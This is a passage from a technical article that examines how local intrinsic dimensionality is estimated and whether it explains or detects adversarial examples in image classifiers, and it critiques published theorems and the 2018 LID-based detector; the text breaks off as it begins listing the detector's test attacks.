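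The estimator expands a circle from one neighbour, starting with radius zero. As the circle grows, its centre moves towards the reference point, reaching it when the circle fills the neighbourhood, so the circle never extends outside. The radius at which the circle reaches another neighbour replaces the ordinary distance between that neighbour and the starting one. The estimator repeats this from every neighbour and from each neighbour's reflection through the reference point, then puts all the radii into the maximum-likelihood formula.

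In an expanded version of the paper, Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2022) report notably smaller variance with similar bias in neighbourhoods of as few as 20 points. The test results in *On the Use of Bagging* are more mixed. With the best k for each method, the tight estimator had a lower mean squared error than the standard one on all 12 data sets of dimension 12 or below, typically by about 40%, but its error was 8% to 25% higher on all seven of dimension 17 or above. The method assumes that LID varies continuously around the reference point, so that its neighbours have nearly the same value, but the 2022 paper reports that the method is more robust than standard estimators near outliers.

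Another option is smoothing, which replaces each point's estimate with the average of its nearest neighbours' estimates. Bagging instead draws several random subsets of the data, called bags, estimates the LID of the same point from each bag and averages the results. If one bag's estimate has variance V and the estimates from two bags have correlation ρ, the average over B bags has variance V·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/B). Adding bags shrinks only the second term. Smaller bags overlap less, which lowers ρ, but the point's k nearest neighbours within each bag are farther away. A minibatch is in effect a single bag, so it also has this wider radius, but there is no averaging to reduce the variance.

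*On the Use of Bagging* compared these methods with ten bags and, for each data set, the settings that gave the smallest error. Relative to the plain maximum-likelihood estimator, the median reduction in mean squared error across the 19 data sets was 47% for bagging, 81% for smoothing and 97% for bagging with smoothing both inside the bags and afterwards. In terms of the typical (root-mean-square) error, four of the data sets came out as follows:

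| Data set | True dimension | Plain | Bagging | Smoothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped sheet | 2 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Sphere | 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cube | 20 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Box | 30 | 10.4 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 2.3 |

Choosing the best settings required knowing the true dimension, which nobody knows for photographs. Some of the improvement also looks like luck. On a spiral surface of dimension 2, the best setting for bagging used 72 neighbours in bags of 105 points. Such a neighbourhood covers most of the surface, so the nearly perfect average estimate probably came from errors that happened to cancel.

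Smoothing has a more basic problem when the aim is to find one unusual input. In all but one of the 19 data sets, every point has the same true dimension, so averaging over neighbours can only help. But an adversarial image may differ greatly in dimension from the clean reference images around it. The study's version of smoothing also includes a point's own estimate only if the point belongs to the reference data, so for a new image it would return only the average for the surrounding clean images.

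Bagging on its own avoids this problem, and it reduces squared error by 47%, or typical error by about 27%. The study recommends 5 to 10 neighbours and bags of at most half the data. It suggests that smaller bags may suit applications that only rank points, since these can tolerate more bias. That is reasonable if the bias is similar for all points, but on the bell curve the bias varies. With a neighbourhood of a fifth of the data, the outlying point ranks far above the central one, although their LID is equal.

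## What a high value at one input can mean

An input can get a high estimate even when the data around it do not vary in more directions. On the bell curve, a point far from the centre got a high estimate although its LID was 1. High estimates at adversarial images may not mean that the data there vary in more directions either. Detecting such images is the best-known use of these estimates, and Ma and colleagues motivate it with an argument about manifolds.

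An attack on a clean image x, which lies on a data manifold S, can change all D coordinates, so the attacked image x′ will very likely lie slightly off S. x′ sits within a connected region of inputs that fool the classifier in the same way. Ma and colleagues take the dimension of this adversarial region as the LID of x′, and the dimension of S as the LID of x. Since D is usually far larger than the dimension of S, x′ should have a much higher LID than x. The LID of x′ has to be estimated from clean neighbours, which they expect to belong to several manifolds that together span more dimensions than any one of them.

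### How many directions an attack uses

An attacker who is allowed to change every coordinate sometimes changes only some of them. JSMA, one of the attacks in Ma and colleagues' tests, changes two pixels at a time and stops once the classifier misclassifies the image.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perturbations of an image, all at right angles to one another, can each fool a network within a fixed size limit. If a share α of the largest possible increase in the network's error is enough to fool it, there are up to 1/α² such directions, as long as the error grows in proportion to the perturbation. For example, if a quarter of the maximum is enough, there can be up to 16. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, they found an average of 44 directions for one simple network and 15 for a convolutional network, the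 type usually used for images. A few very vulnerable images had more than 200. These averages are above the 7 to 13 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for the digits themselves, but far below 784.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricts the perturbation to a fixed subspace of the input space and finds that adversarial examples become hard to produce when the subspace has few dimensions, even if the perturbation is allowed to be large.

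Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a much higher figure in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They sampled inputs that a CIFAR-10 classifier assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Measured by how evenly their variance is spread over directions, these samples occupy about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class occupy about 10. An estimator based on each sample's two nearest neighbours gave at least 500 for the samples and about 20 for natural images. Every sample began as random noise and was adjusted until the network was confident, so some of the spread may be left over from the starting points. These figures also describe the whole region that the network assigns to a class, whereas Tramèr and colleagues counted the directions open to a limited attack on one image.

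### Does the attacked image leave the manifold?

Adversarial perturbations usually move an image off the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on a data set whose manifold they knew, because they had generated it with a program that shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated letters from 1,000 typefaces. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image the program could produce with the same letter and typeface. It was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the perturbation, which means the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They got the same result on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from 50 nearest neighbours.

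*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) compares attacks that can move an input only along an approximate manifold with attacks that can move it only away from the manifold. Attacks away from the manifold needed perturbations 1% to 3% larger than an unrestricted attack did. Attacks along the manifold needed perturbations 3.6 times as large on MNIST, 5.7 times on ImageNet and 6.2 times on CIFAR-10.

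But random noise also moves an input off the manifold. A random direction in D dimensions has on average only m/D of its squared length along an m-dimensional manifold, which is 0.65% for m = 20 and D = 3,072. So being off the manifold is not enough to distinguish an attack from harmless noise of the same size.

Some adversarial examples also stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues made such examples by adjusting the inputs of an image generator, which caused changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks kept approximately on the manifold succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks, and suggests that leaving the manifold does not fully explain why adversarial examples exist.

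*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses data spread evenly over two concentric spheres. Its attack keeps each point on its original sphere, and according to Stutz and colleagues, it still found errors there. On an evenly covered sphere, every point has the same distribution of distances to the data. A misclassified point therefore has exactly the same LID, and the same growth rate at every distance, as a correctly classified point on the same sphere.

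### Data and decisions have different dimensions

The main problem with the argument is that LID depends on where data lie, while the adversarial region depends on what a classifier does with inputs, most of which never occur. Ma and colleagues look for neighbours only among clean images, which do not fill that region. Retraining the classifier to label x′ correctly would remove the adversarial region around x′, but it would not change the pixel distances from x′ to the clean data or any estimate computed from them.

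The dimension of the classifier's region also doesn't separate attacked images from clean ones. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if it is more than 90% confident about an image, it is also more than 90% confident about every image in a small enough ball around that image. The ball has all D dimensions whether the label is right or wrong. In effect, the argument compares the dimension of the data at x with the dimension of the classifier's region at x′.

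The measurements also fit this explanation poorly. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues could tell attacked images apart only late in the network, starting at the dense layers, and most clearly at the final layer. The ten outputs of that layer sum to one, so they can vary in at most nine dimensions, and the gap between 3,072 pixels and a low-dimensional manifold no longer applies. The estimate can still be far above nine. Suppose most clean images give outputs close to certainty for one class, and an attacked image gives 50% each to two classes. Its distance to the clean images of both classes is then about 0.71. If its neighbours lie evenly between 0.69 and 0.71 away, the estimate is about 70. It is this high because the attacked image has no close neighbours, so even its nearest ones are all almost equally far away.

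### A point above a sheet

The same effect appears in a case simple enough to work out exactly. Let clean data cover a flat m-dimensional sheet evenly, and put x′ at height h above it. A data point at distance s from the spot directly below x′ is at distance √(s² + h²) from x′. A ball of radius r around x′ therefore cuts the sheet in a disc of radius √(r² − h²), or its m-dimensional equivalent. For r greater than h,

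F(r) is proportional to (r² − h²)^(m/2), and the growth rate r·F'(r)/F(r) is m·r²/(r² − h²).

With a two-dimensional sheet and a height of 1, the growth rate and the estimate from a very large number of neighbours within r are:

| Outer radius r | Growth rate at r | Large-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.5 | 21.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 2.1 |

The estimate exceeds the growth rate because it averages over all the neighbours, and the growth rate is higher at the nearer ones. For this sheet, the estimate equals 1/(1/2 − ln r/(r² − 1)).

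The data are two-dimensional throughout, and the growth rate is close to 2 when r is large. But it rises without limit as r falls towards 1. Below 1 there are no data, so F is zero and the growth rate is undefined. Strictly speaking, the LID of x′ is therefore undefined rather than high.

In terms of the disc's radius s, the growth rate is m·(1 + h²/s²), so the effect of the height h depends on its size relative to the width of the neighbourhood. For m = 20, the large-sample estimate is 20.2 if the height is a tenth of the disc's radius, and about 42 if the height equals the radius. With 20 neighbours, the sampling error is about 27%, so the difference between 20 and 20.2 would be undetectable.

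Faint perturbations probably fall nearer the first case in pixel space, particularly when the neighbours come from a minibatch of 100 and are far away. That would explain why Ma and colleagues' attacked images did not stand out at the input. Later layers can enlarge the displacement because the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the network's output. When Ma and colleagues instead added random noise of the same size, which is not chosen for that effect, the final-layer estimates for the noisy images overlapped with those for clean ones.

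If the noise in real images spreads the clean data smoothly through all D dimensions, however thinly, then the density is positive and finite at both x and x′. Both points then have an LID of D, so LID cannot distinguish them. Without such noise, only x has an LID, because there is a gap in the data around x′. Any difference that a detector finds must therefore come from growth rates at positive distances.

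### Neighbours from several manifolds

Ma and colleagues' last step concerns the estimate itself: neighbours from several manifolds should make it high. Distances do not behave that way. If the data are a mixture of two sets, F is the sum of their contributions F₁ and F₂, and its growth rate is

(F₁/F) × (growth rate of F₁) + (F₂/F) × (growth rate of F₂).

Where two structures meet, the growth rate is a weighted average of their separate growth rates, so it cannot exceed the larger one. For example, ten straight wires that meet at a point can span ten dimensions, but the length of wire within a distance r of that point is 10r, so its growth rate is 1.

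A second manifold can raise the growth rate only if it has a higher dimension or lies at some distance from the point. For example, a clean point on a single two-dimensional sheet has a growth rate of 2. If an equally dense parallel sheet lies one unit away, the point's growth rate at r = 1.5 is 2.57. If the sheets are instead two units apart and the point is midway between them, its growth rate at r = 1.5 is 3.6. A single sheet one unit away would give the same value, so this increase comes from the distance to the sheets, not the number of sheets.

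Clean images have mixed neighbourhoods as well, since a minibatch holds too few images of any one class to supply all 20 neighbours.

### A theorem about perturbed points

*Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* aims to supply the proof that earlier work lacked. It derives lower and upper bounds on the LID of a perturbed point, argues that the lower bound in particular tends to rise with the size of the perturbation, and checks the bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

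The sheet shows how such a relation can arise. Of the data points on a two-dimensional sheet, consider the share within 1 unit of the spot below x′ and the share within 2 units, which is four times as large. As x′ rises, both shares stay the same while the distances to their edges become more alike. The two-ball formula then gives:

| Height of x′ | Distances to the two edges | Two-ball value |
|---|---|---|
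| 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 and 2.24 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.24 and 2.83 | 5.9 |

The value rises with the perturbation, as one would expect from the theorem, but it is a growth rate between two positive distances. A theorem about LID itself requires data at every small distance from the perturbed point. This condition does not hold off the manifold, where most attacks end up.

F also depends on the point from which one measures distance. When x′ moves, both its distance to a given neighbour and the share of data within any fixed distance of it change. Either change can raise or lower a bound that contains F at such a distance, so one cannot find the effect of a larger perturbation by holding F fixed in the formula. Experiments on finite image collections do not resolve this, because they supply only estimates, and the two-ball values above would rise in the same way whether or not the limit existed.

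### Is the point simply an outlier?

If the estimate is high because of the height of x′ above the data, a measure of distance or density might detect x′ just as well. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) base their argument about off-manifold attacks on distance alone. They study models that place images and texts in a common space, and assume that the representations vary much more in some directions than in others. From this they derive that an attacked image has a greater expected distance to a random clean example than the original image had. They then treat LID as one possible score, alongside the mean distance to the nearest neighbours, a density estimate and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre of the data relative to the spread in each direction.

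Ma and colleagues compare two points that have the same density score and the same mean distance to their neighbours, but different LID estimates (4.36 and 1.53). This seems to show that density misses something. But each point has 50 neighbours within the same radius, and if the mean distance covers all 50, the method of moments would give both points the same estimate, because it uses only the mean and the radius. The difference would then have to come from how the distances are spread around their mean. Taking the logarithm of the distances gives very close neighbours a large effect on the estimate, and the point with the lower estimate presumably has some. A gap around the other point would be enough to explain its 4.36.

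*Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (von Brünken, Houle and Zimek, 2015) proposed a score for ordinary outlier detection that uses an estimate of intrinsic dimension where classic scores use density. Houle's criterion, which compares the growth rate near a point with the point's LID, assumes that the limit defining LID exists. That limit does not exist for the point above the sheet. The second-order measure is the relative rate at which the growth rate changes with distance, and a negative value marks an inlier. Above the sheet it is −2h²/(r² − h²), or −1.6 at a height of 1 and a radius of 1.5, so the criterion would classify the point as an inlier even though it lies away from all the data.

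Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, use LID differently. They cite evidence that outliers tend to have high LID in practice, but derive their own score from a ratio of densities: how much data lies around a typical neighbour, compared with how much lies around the point under test. The derivation allows the distribution to have a break at that point. For a point q with k nearest neighbours o, the score is the average of

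(distance from q to its k-th neighbour / distance from o to its k-th neighbour)^(LID estimate at o).

The score uses the local dimension of the neighbours as the exponent and does not use the LID of q. If q is 1.5 times as far from its k-th neighbour as its neighbours are from theirs, its score is 1.5², or 2.25, where the data are two-dimensional and 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,300, where they are 20-dimensional. The simplified local outlier factor, a popular older score, in effect sets every exponent to 1.

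They tested the score on 480 synthetic data sets, each with one eight-dimensional cluster and another with 2 to 32 dimensions. When both clusters had eight dimensions, all the methods did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, the older methods did worse than the new score, and the plain distance to the k-th neighbour lost almost one percentage point of AUC for each dimension of difference. That method tends to flag points from the higher-dimensional cluster, for much the same reason that a fixed LID threshold flags complicated classes of image. Across 393 real data sets, the new score's advantage tended to grow with the variation in LID estimates, but the correlations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.34.

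For an ideal 20-dimensional sheet, raising a point above the sheet by a tenth of the neighbourhood's radius increases this density ratio by about 10%, but the LID estimate by only about 1%. If height above the sheet is the cause of a high value, the density ratio detects it more directly. LID estimates, however, are unaffected by uniform changes in density, so they do not flag a clean image only because it lies in a sparse part of the manifold.

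### Telling the causes apart

The possible causes make different predictions about what happens when closer neighbours become available, for instance because the clean reference set grows while k stays the same:

| Cause of a high estimate | Effect of closer neighbours | Another check |
|---|---|---|
| The clean data vary in more directions there | The estimate levels off at a high value | Nearby clean points also have high estimates |
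| The point lies off the manifold | The estimate keeps rising | The distance to the nearest neighbour stops shrinking, and moving the point back onto the manifold removes the excess |
| Neighbours come from several manifolds, one of which contains the point | The estimate falls to the dimension of the point's own manifold | Restricting the neighbours to one class changes the estimate |
| Sampling error | The estimate has no consistent trend | Separate random minibatches disagree |

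For the first two rows, the comparison has to use distances larger than the scale of the noise in the clean data. At smaller distances, the growth rate approaches D around both clean and attacked points.

Ma and colleagues found that minibatches of 1,000 improved detection, which is consistent with either of the first two rows because closer neighbours would sharpen both kinds of difference. Moving the point back onto the manifold is a more decisive check. Stutz and colleagues did this with their typefaces by searching for the closest picture on the manifold. Doing the same with photographs requires an approximate manifold, and an error in the approximation could be mistaken for height above the manifold.

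## Whether high local dimension makes a classifier easier to fool

People often confuse the claim that clean inputs with a high LID are easier to attack with the claim that an attack raises an image's LID estimate, but either could be true without the other. The perturbation needed to fool a classifier on a high-LID image might be too faint to change the image's estimate much, while a low-LID image might need a strong perturbation that carries it far off the manifold. A theorem supports the claim about clean inputs, but it is about nearest neighbours, and most classifiers that people attack are neural networks.

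### Reordering the neighbours

The simplest nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) proves that such classifiers become easier to fool as LID rises, because less noise is needed, in expectation, to make an input's k-th nearest neighbour its nearest. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to retrieval, where a system returns the stored items most similar to a query.

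The power law gives the size of the effect. The share of data within distance r of the query is proportional to r^LID. The ball that reaches the k-th neighbour holds k points and the ball that reaches the nearest holds one, so the ratio of the two distances is typically about k^(−1/LID). Moving the k-th neighbour straight towards the query by a fraction

1 − k^(−1/LID)

of its distance therefore brings it level with the nearest. To reach rank j instead of rank 1, the fraction is 1 − (j/k)^(1/LID).

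With k = 100, the fraction is 0.90 at LID 2, 0.21 at LID 20 and 0.045 at LID 100. At high LID it is close to ln(k)/LID, so doubling LID halves it. The neighbour's rank, k, matters much less, since starting from the 10,000th neighbour instead of the 100th only doubles the fraction.

In the 2020 version of the theorem, any shift slightly larger than this fraction is certain to succeed once the data set is large enough. Teddy Furon, a co-author of that paper, later corrected this in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020). The later paper derives the full distribution of the required shift, which stays random however large the data set grows. The shift is 1 − B^(1/LID), where B is the share of data closer than the nearest neighbour divided by the share closer than the k-th. B behaves like the smallest of k − 1 random numbers between 0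 and 1. The simple formula replaces B with 1/k, but B is at least 1/k with probability only (1 − 1/k)^(k−1), so for k = 100 a shift of exactly the size in the formula succeeds about 37% of the time, whatever the LID.

| LID | Shift by the simple formula | Median shift required | Shift that suffices in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.066 |

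The correction removes the certainty but leaves the dependence on LID almost unchanged.

The theorem covers four cases. The attacker can move the query closer to a target item or farther from it, and can try to change either the query's list of neighbours (query-centred) or the target's (target-centred). Altering a picture of a flower so that a search returns pictures of the Eiffel Tower is a query-centred attack that moves the query closer. Altering an upload so that a filter no longer matches it to a forbidden image is a query-centred attack that moves the query farther away. A seller who wants a product to appear among the items most similar to a bestseller needs a target-centred attack that moves the product closer, and one who wants it off such a list needs a target-centred attack that moves it farther away.

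Moving away takes a larger relative shift than moving closer. Pushing the nearest item out to rank k takes a shift of about k^(1/LID) − 1 times its original distance. For k = 100, that is 9 at LID 2, 0.26 at LID 20 and 0.047 at LID 100. The target-centred cases are simpler than the query-centred ones, because moving the query changes all of its own distances at once but leaves the target's distances to all other items fixed. Furon's treatment of a moving query uses the target's LID, on the argument that in a very large data set the query and target are so close that they have the same LID.

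### What the theorem assumes

The distances from the query must be independent draws from one distribution, and that distribution must follow a power law near zero with LID as its exponent. The data set must grow without limit while the ranks stay fixed. The attacker must also be able to move a point in a straight line in the space where the system measures distance. If that space is a network's activation space, there may be no image that produces the required activations.

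Furon checked the distribution on six collections, four with a billion items each. For every query, he computed an LID estimate and the required shift from the distances to its 100 or 1,000 nearest neighbours, and the two varied together much as predicted. For CIFAR and ImageNet, which have 50,000 and about 1.2 million items, the shifts differed from the predictions by about 0.03 after rescaling to an LID of 10, because convergence is slow. In three of the billion-item collections, some queries needed much larger shifts to bring the hundredth neighbour to first place. Furon attributes this to the nearest few items being true matches or near-copies of the query, with distances distributed differently from the rest.

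Both numbers come from the same list of distances, so the agreement mainly confirms that the distances follow a power law. The experiment did not involve altering any image or fooling any classifier.

The shift is also measured relative to the distance of the k-th neighbour, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually have a fixed size limit. Suppose a million points evenly fill a ball of radius 1 around the query. The hundredth neighbour is then about 0.01 away in 2 dimensions, 0.63 away in 20 and 0.91 away in 100. To become the nearest neighbour, it must move about 0.009, 0.13 and 0.04 closer, respectively. Going from 2 dimensions to 20 cuts the relative shift by three quarters but makes the absolute shift 14 times as large. Under a fixed size limit, the query with an LID of 20 is therefore harder to attack in this example than the one with an LID of 2.

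In classification, changing an input's nearest neighbour changes its label only if the new neighbour belongs to another class. As the data set grows with k fixed, all k neighbours get closer to the input. If there is a gap between the classes, they eventually all share its label, and reordering them can spoil a search result without changing the classification. For example, suppose two classes fill two parallel m-dimensional sheets, one unit apart. With dense data, a nearest-neighbour classifier switches labels about halfway between them, so an attacker has to move an input by about 0.5 units whether m is 2 or 200.

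A network that has learned the same halfway boundary has the same margin. But a network's boundary can also lie much closer to the data, since ordinary training only tests the network on the sheets themselves. Most of the work on trained networks is about what happens in the directions that lead off the data.

### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study networks with one hidden layer that sort clustered data into two classes. They embed a d-dimensional signal in a D-dimensional space without changing distances within a cluster, and add a small random offset to each cluster. The dimension gap is g = D − d.

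Training to convergence makes each hidden unit's weights a weighted sum of training examples. The weights therefore include the clusters' offsets in the g directions that carry no signal. On clean data, these components contribute little more than a constant, so they don't reduce accuracy. But an attacker who moves an input along these directions can change the hidden units' outputs and flip the predicted class.

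By the theorem, such an off-manifold attack needs a length of at most d/√(g·τ²), up to constants, where τ² is the variance of the offset in each coordinate. If the offset's overall length stays fixed while D grows, τ² shrinks in proportion to 1/D and the bound levels off. The attack then spreads over more and more coordinates, so the largest change to any one coordinate tends to zero.

Their MNIST experiment separates ambient dimension from LID by adding a grey border to every digit. A three-pixel border increases an image from 784 pixels to 1,156. The border is identical in every picture, so the distances between pictures, and therefore their LIDs, stay the same. Yet networks trained on images with wider borders were fooled by perturbations of smaller total length, a difference that LID in pixel space cannot explain.

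They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Going from 64 to 320 pixels a side multiplied the number of coordinates by 25, but an estimate of intrinsic dimension based on each image's two nearest neighbours rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, and those trained at higher resolutions were easier to attack with the same limit on the change to each pixel.

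These results are little help in identifying which image in a collection is easiest to fool, because the gap hardly varies between images. If one digit has a local dimension of 10 and another has 30, their gaps are 774 and 754. The bound also grows with d, which is the opposite of the trend in the neighbour theorem. In a simulation with D fixed at 2,000, Haldar and colleagues found that networks became more robust as d increased. However, the simulated cluster centres lie farther from the origin, and so from each other, when d is larger. This greater distance between the classes may explain part of the added robustness.

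Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested ambient dimension on a larger scale. They shrank the same pictures of seeds, food and machine-made scenes to four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, some with defences. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For a seed classifier protected by JPEG compression, the required change fell from 29 millionths at the lowest resolution to 6.6 millionths at the highest, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Averaging per pixel is a reasonable way to compare resolutions, since enlarging pictures also increases the total distance between them.

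Their results do not establish the cause. Concentration of measure is a popular explanation: if data spread smoothly over a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any region of substantial volume, including regions that the classifier gets wrong. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the fraction of the space occupied by each class shrank rapidly as resolution rose. When they put their measurements into one of the best-known concentration theorems, the guaranteed minimum probability of an adversarial example was negative and therefore uninformative. They did not measure LID, and their results may depend on how networks are built as much as on geometry.

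### Dimension by layer

Adversarial training, the most established defence, adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It helps some kinds of network much more than others. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the dimension of the data in different layers. Where the data have few dimensions compared with the width of the layer, a perturbation is more likely to move an input off the manifold. The paper argues that off-manifold examples mainly improve robustness, while on-manifold examples mainly improve accuracy on clean inputs.

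Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues reported the measurements in an earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024). They estimated one global dimension for each layer and divided it by the layer's width. In image classifiers and in text generators such as LLaMA, this ratio was lowest in the first layer. In BERT and RoBERTa, language models often used to classify text, it fell with depth to its lowest value in the last layer.

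They therefore trained BERT against perturbations of its last layer. On Yelp reviews, its accuracy under three word-substitution attacks averaged 75.9%, compared with 8.0% after ordinary training and 10.6% with a method that perturbs the first layer. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 97.0%. The gain is large, but dimension and depth change together in BERT, so comparing its layers does not isolate the effect of dimension. The comparison also concerns which layer to defend. It gives no reason to expect one review to be easier to attack than another, because every review passes through the same layers and each layer has a single global estimate of dimension.

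### The dimension of what a network accepts

A network can confidently assign a class to a region that extends in almost every direction of input space. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that such a region passes close to any image, so a small perturbation is enough to move the image into it. In a simplified model with ellipsoids in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the mean squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose from low to full. For comparison, the mean squared distance between two random points is about 512.

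They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Under strong attacks, the least robust misclassified every image, while the most robust still classified more than 70% correctly. By their variance-based measure, the region's dimension fell from about 3,060 in the least robust network to about 250 in the most robust ones. It was near 100 for a few classes in the most robust networks, and some samples there were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer, whereas samples otherwise look like noise.

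The correlation between dimension and robustness is clear, but noise left over from the samples' starting points may account for part of it. If a slight adjustment makes the network confident, the sample is still mostly noise and the measured dimension stays high. A robust network requires larger adjustments, which leave less of the noise. Dimension and robustness would then be correlated because of how far the samples moved, even if the shape of the region had no effect of its own. The 90% confidence threshold also affects the networks differently. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so their sampled regions leave out many ordinary photographs.

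*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a similar correlation for another quantity, effective dimensionality, which measures the complexity of a trained model. Robustness fell almost linearly as effective dimensionality rose.

### Which inputs are vulnerable?

These results use the word "dimension" for different things, and they disagree even about the direction of the effect:

| Result | Dimension concerned | What the researchers compared | Effect of a higher value |
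|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour theorem | LID of the data around a point | Rankings of neighbours | Smaller relative shift needed |
| Haldar and colleagues, D varied | Ambient | Networks trained on padded or resized images | Less robust |
| Haldar and colleagues, d varied | Intrinsic, the same throughout each data set | Networks trained on simulated data | More robust |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Ambient | Networks trained at different resolutions | Less robust |
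| Altinisik and colleagues | Global, for each layer | Layers and types of network | Less benefit from adversarial training |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Global, for the region assigned to a class | Networks of differing robustness | Less robust |

Only the neighbour theorem concerns LID at individual points, and it predicts changes in ranking. None of the experiments on trained networks tests whether the clean images with the highest LID are the easiest to turn into adversarial examples.

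A direct test would use one trained network, estimate LID at each clean image and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification of that image. It would also need to compare images at similar distances from the nearest example of another class. Otherwise LID could correlate with perturbation size just because more varied classes lie closer to other classes. With 20 neighbours per estimate, sampling error alone would obscure differences in LID of less than about 25%, so the test would need many images or larger neighbourhoods.

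## The 2018 detector of adversarial images

The best-known detector based on LID relies on the other claim, that an attack raises an image's LID estimate. Ma and colleagues motivated the detector with their argument about manifolds, but it can work even if that argument is wrong, as long as the estimates for attacked images differ from those for other images in a way that a simple classifier can learn.

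### From minibatch to detector

Ma and colleagues start with a trained image classifier and a set of clean images that it classifies correctly, which they divide at random into minibatches of 100. For each minibatch, they:

1. attack every image, which gives 100 adversarial copies;
2. add random noise to every image, which gives 100 noisy copies with perturbations of the same size;
3. run all 300 images through the classifier and record the activations at every layer;
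4. estimate the LID of each image at each layer from its 20 nearest neighbours among the 100 clean images (30 for SVHN).

This turns each image into a list of estimates, one per layer, or 26 for CIFAR-10. A logistic regression then learns to distinguish the lists from adversarial images from the rest. It converts a weighted sum of the estimates into a probability that the image is adversarial. For a new image, the operator computes the same kind of list using a minibatch of clean training images.

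The noisy copies count as negatives, like the clean images, because a classifier should tolerate random noise and a detector should not flag it. They also make the test harder. If all the negatives were clean, a detector could do well by flagging any altered image.

Ma and colleagues took this design from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). In that earlier study, the noise cut the accuracy of a house-number classifier from 92.2% to 79.2%, so some of the negatives were images that the classifier got wrong. Another weakness is that, with the faintest attacks, the noisy copies are almost duplicates of the clean images. For example, the optimization-based attack on CIFAR-10 typically changes a colour value by less than two steps out of 255, and random noise of that size barely alters a photograph.

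### The image's own original

The published algorithm picks an attacked image's neighbours from a minibatch that includes its clean original. In pixel space, the original is usually by far the nearest neighbour. Suppose the other neighbours are spaced as they would be in 20 dimensions, and the original is 25 times closer than the farthest. Counting the original then cuts the dimensionality estimate from about 21 to about 5. A detector could therefore succeed just by detecting that the original is in the minibatch. This would be useless in practice, because an operator who receives an attacked photograph doesn't have the original.

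The released code, *lid adversarial subspace detection* (Ma, 2018), avoids most of this problem. It sorts the distances from an image to the 100 clean images and discards the shortest distance, which is a clean image's zero distance to itself or, for an attacked or noisy copy, normally the distance to the original, at least in the early layers.

The published results fit this rule, since Ma and colleagues found AUCs above 50% only from the dense layers onwards. If the original image had been counted, attacked and noisy copies would both have had much lower estimates than clean images at the input, and a detector using the input alone could have reached an AUC of about 75%.

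However, the code discards the nearest clean image without checking that it is the original. In the network's later layers, an attack can bring an image closer to clean images of the wrong class than to its own original. The code then discards a genuine neighbour instead of the original, which it does not do for clean images and should rarely do for noisy ones. Under the ideal power law with k = 20, this error alone raises the LID estimate by about 16%. Even if every image had the same LID, the estimates from a single affected layer would give an AUC of about 67%.

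This effect is too small to explain the best results, but it could contribute to them. It would disappear with a fresh minibatch, because that would contain neither the original of an attacked image nor a copy of a clean one. Ma and colleagues prescribe a fresh minibatch for new images, but in their tests each attacked image's minibatch included its original. The code changed after publication, so we can't tell from it exactly how they computed the published numbers.

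### Results on three image collections

The classifiers were small convolutional networks. The one for MNIST had 5 layers and an accuracy of 99.29% on clean test images, the one for CIFAR-10 had 12 layers and an accuracy of 84.56%, and the one for SVHN had 6 layers and an accuracy of 92.18%. Ma and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of the correctly classified test images and their copies, and tested it on the other 20%, about 1,700 images of each kind for CIFAR-10.

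They used five attacks:

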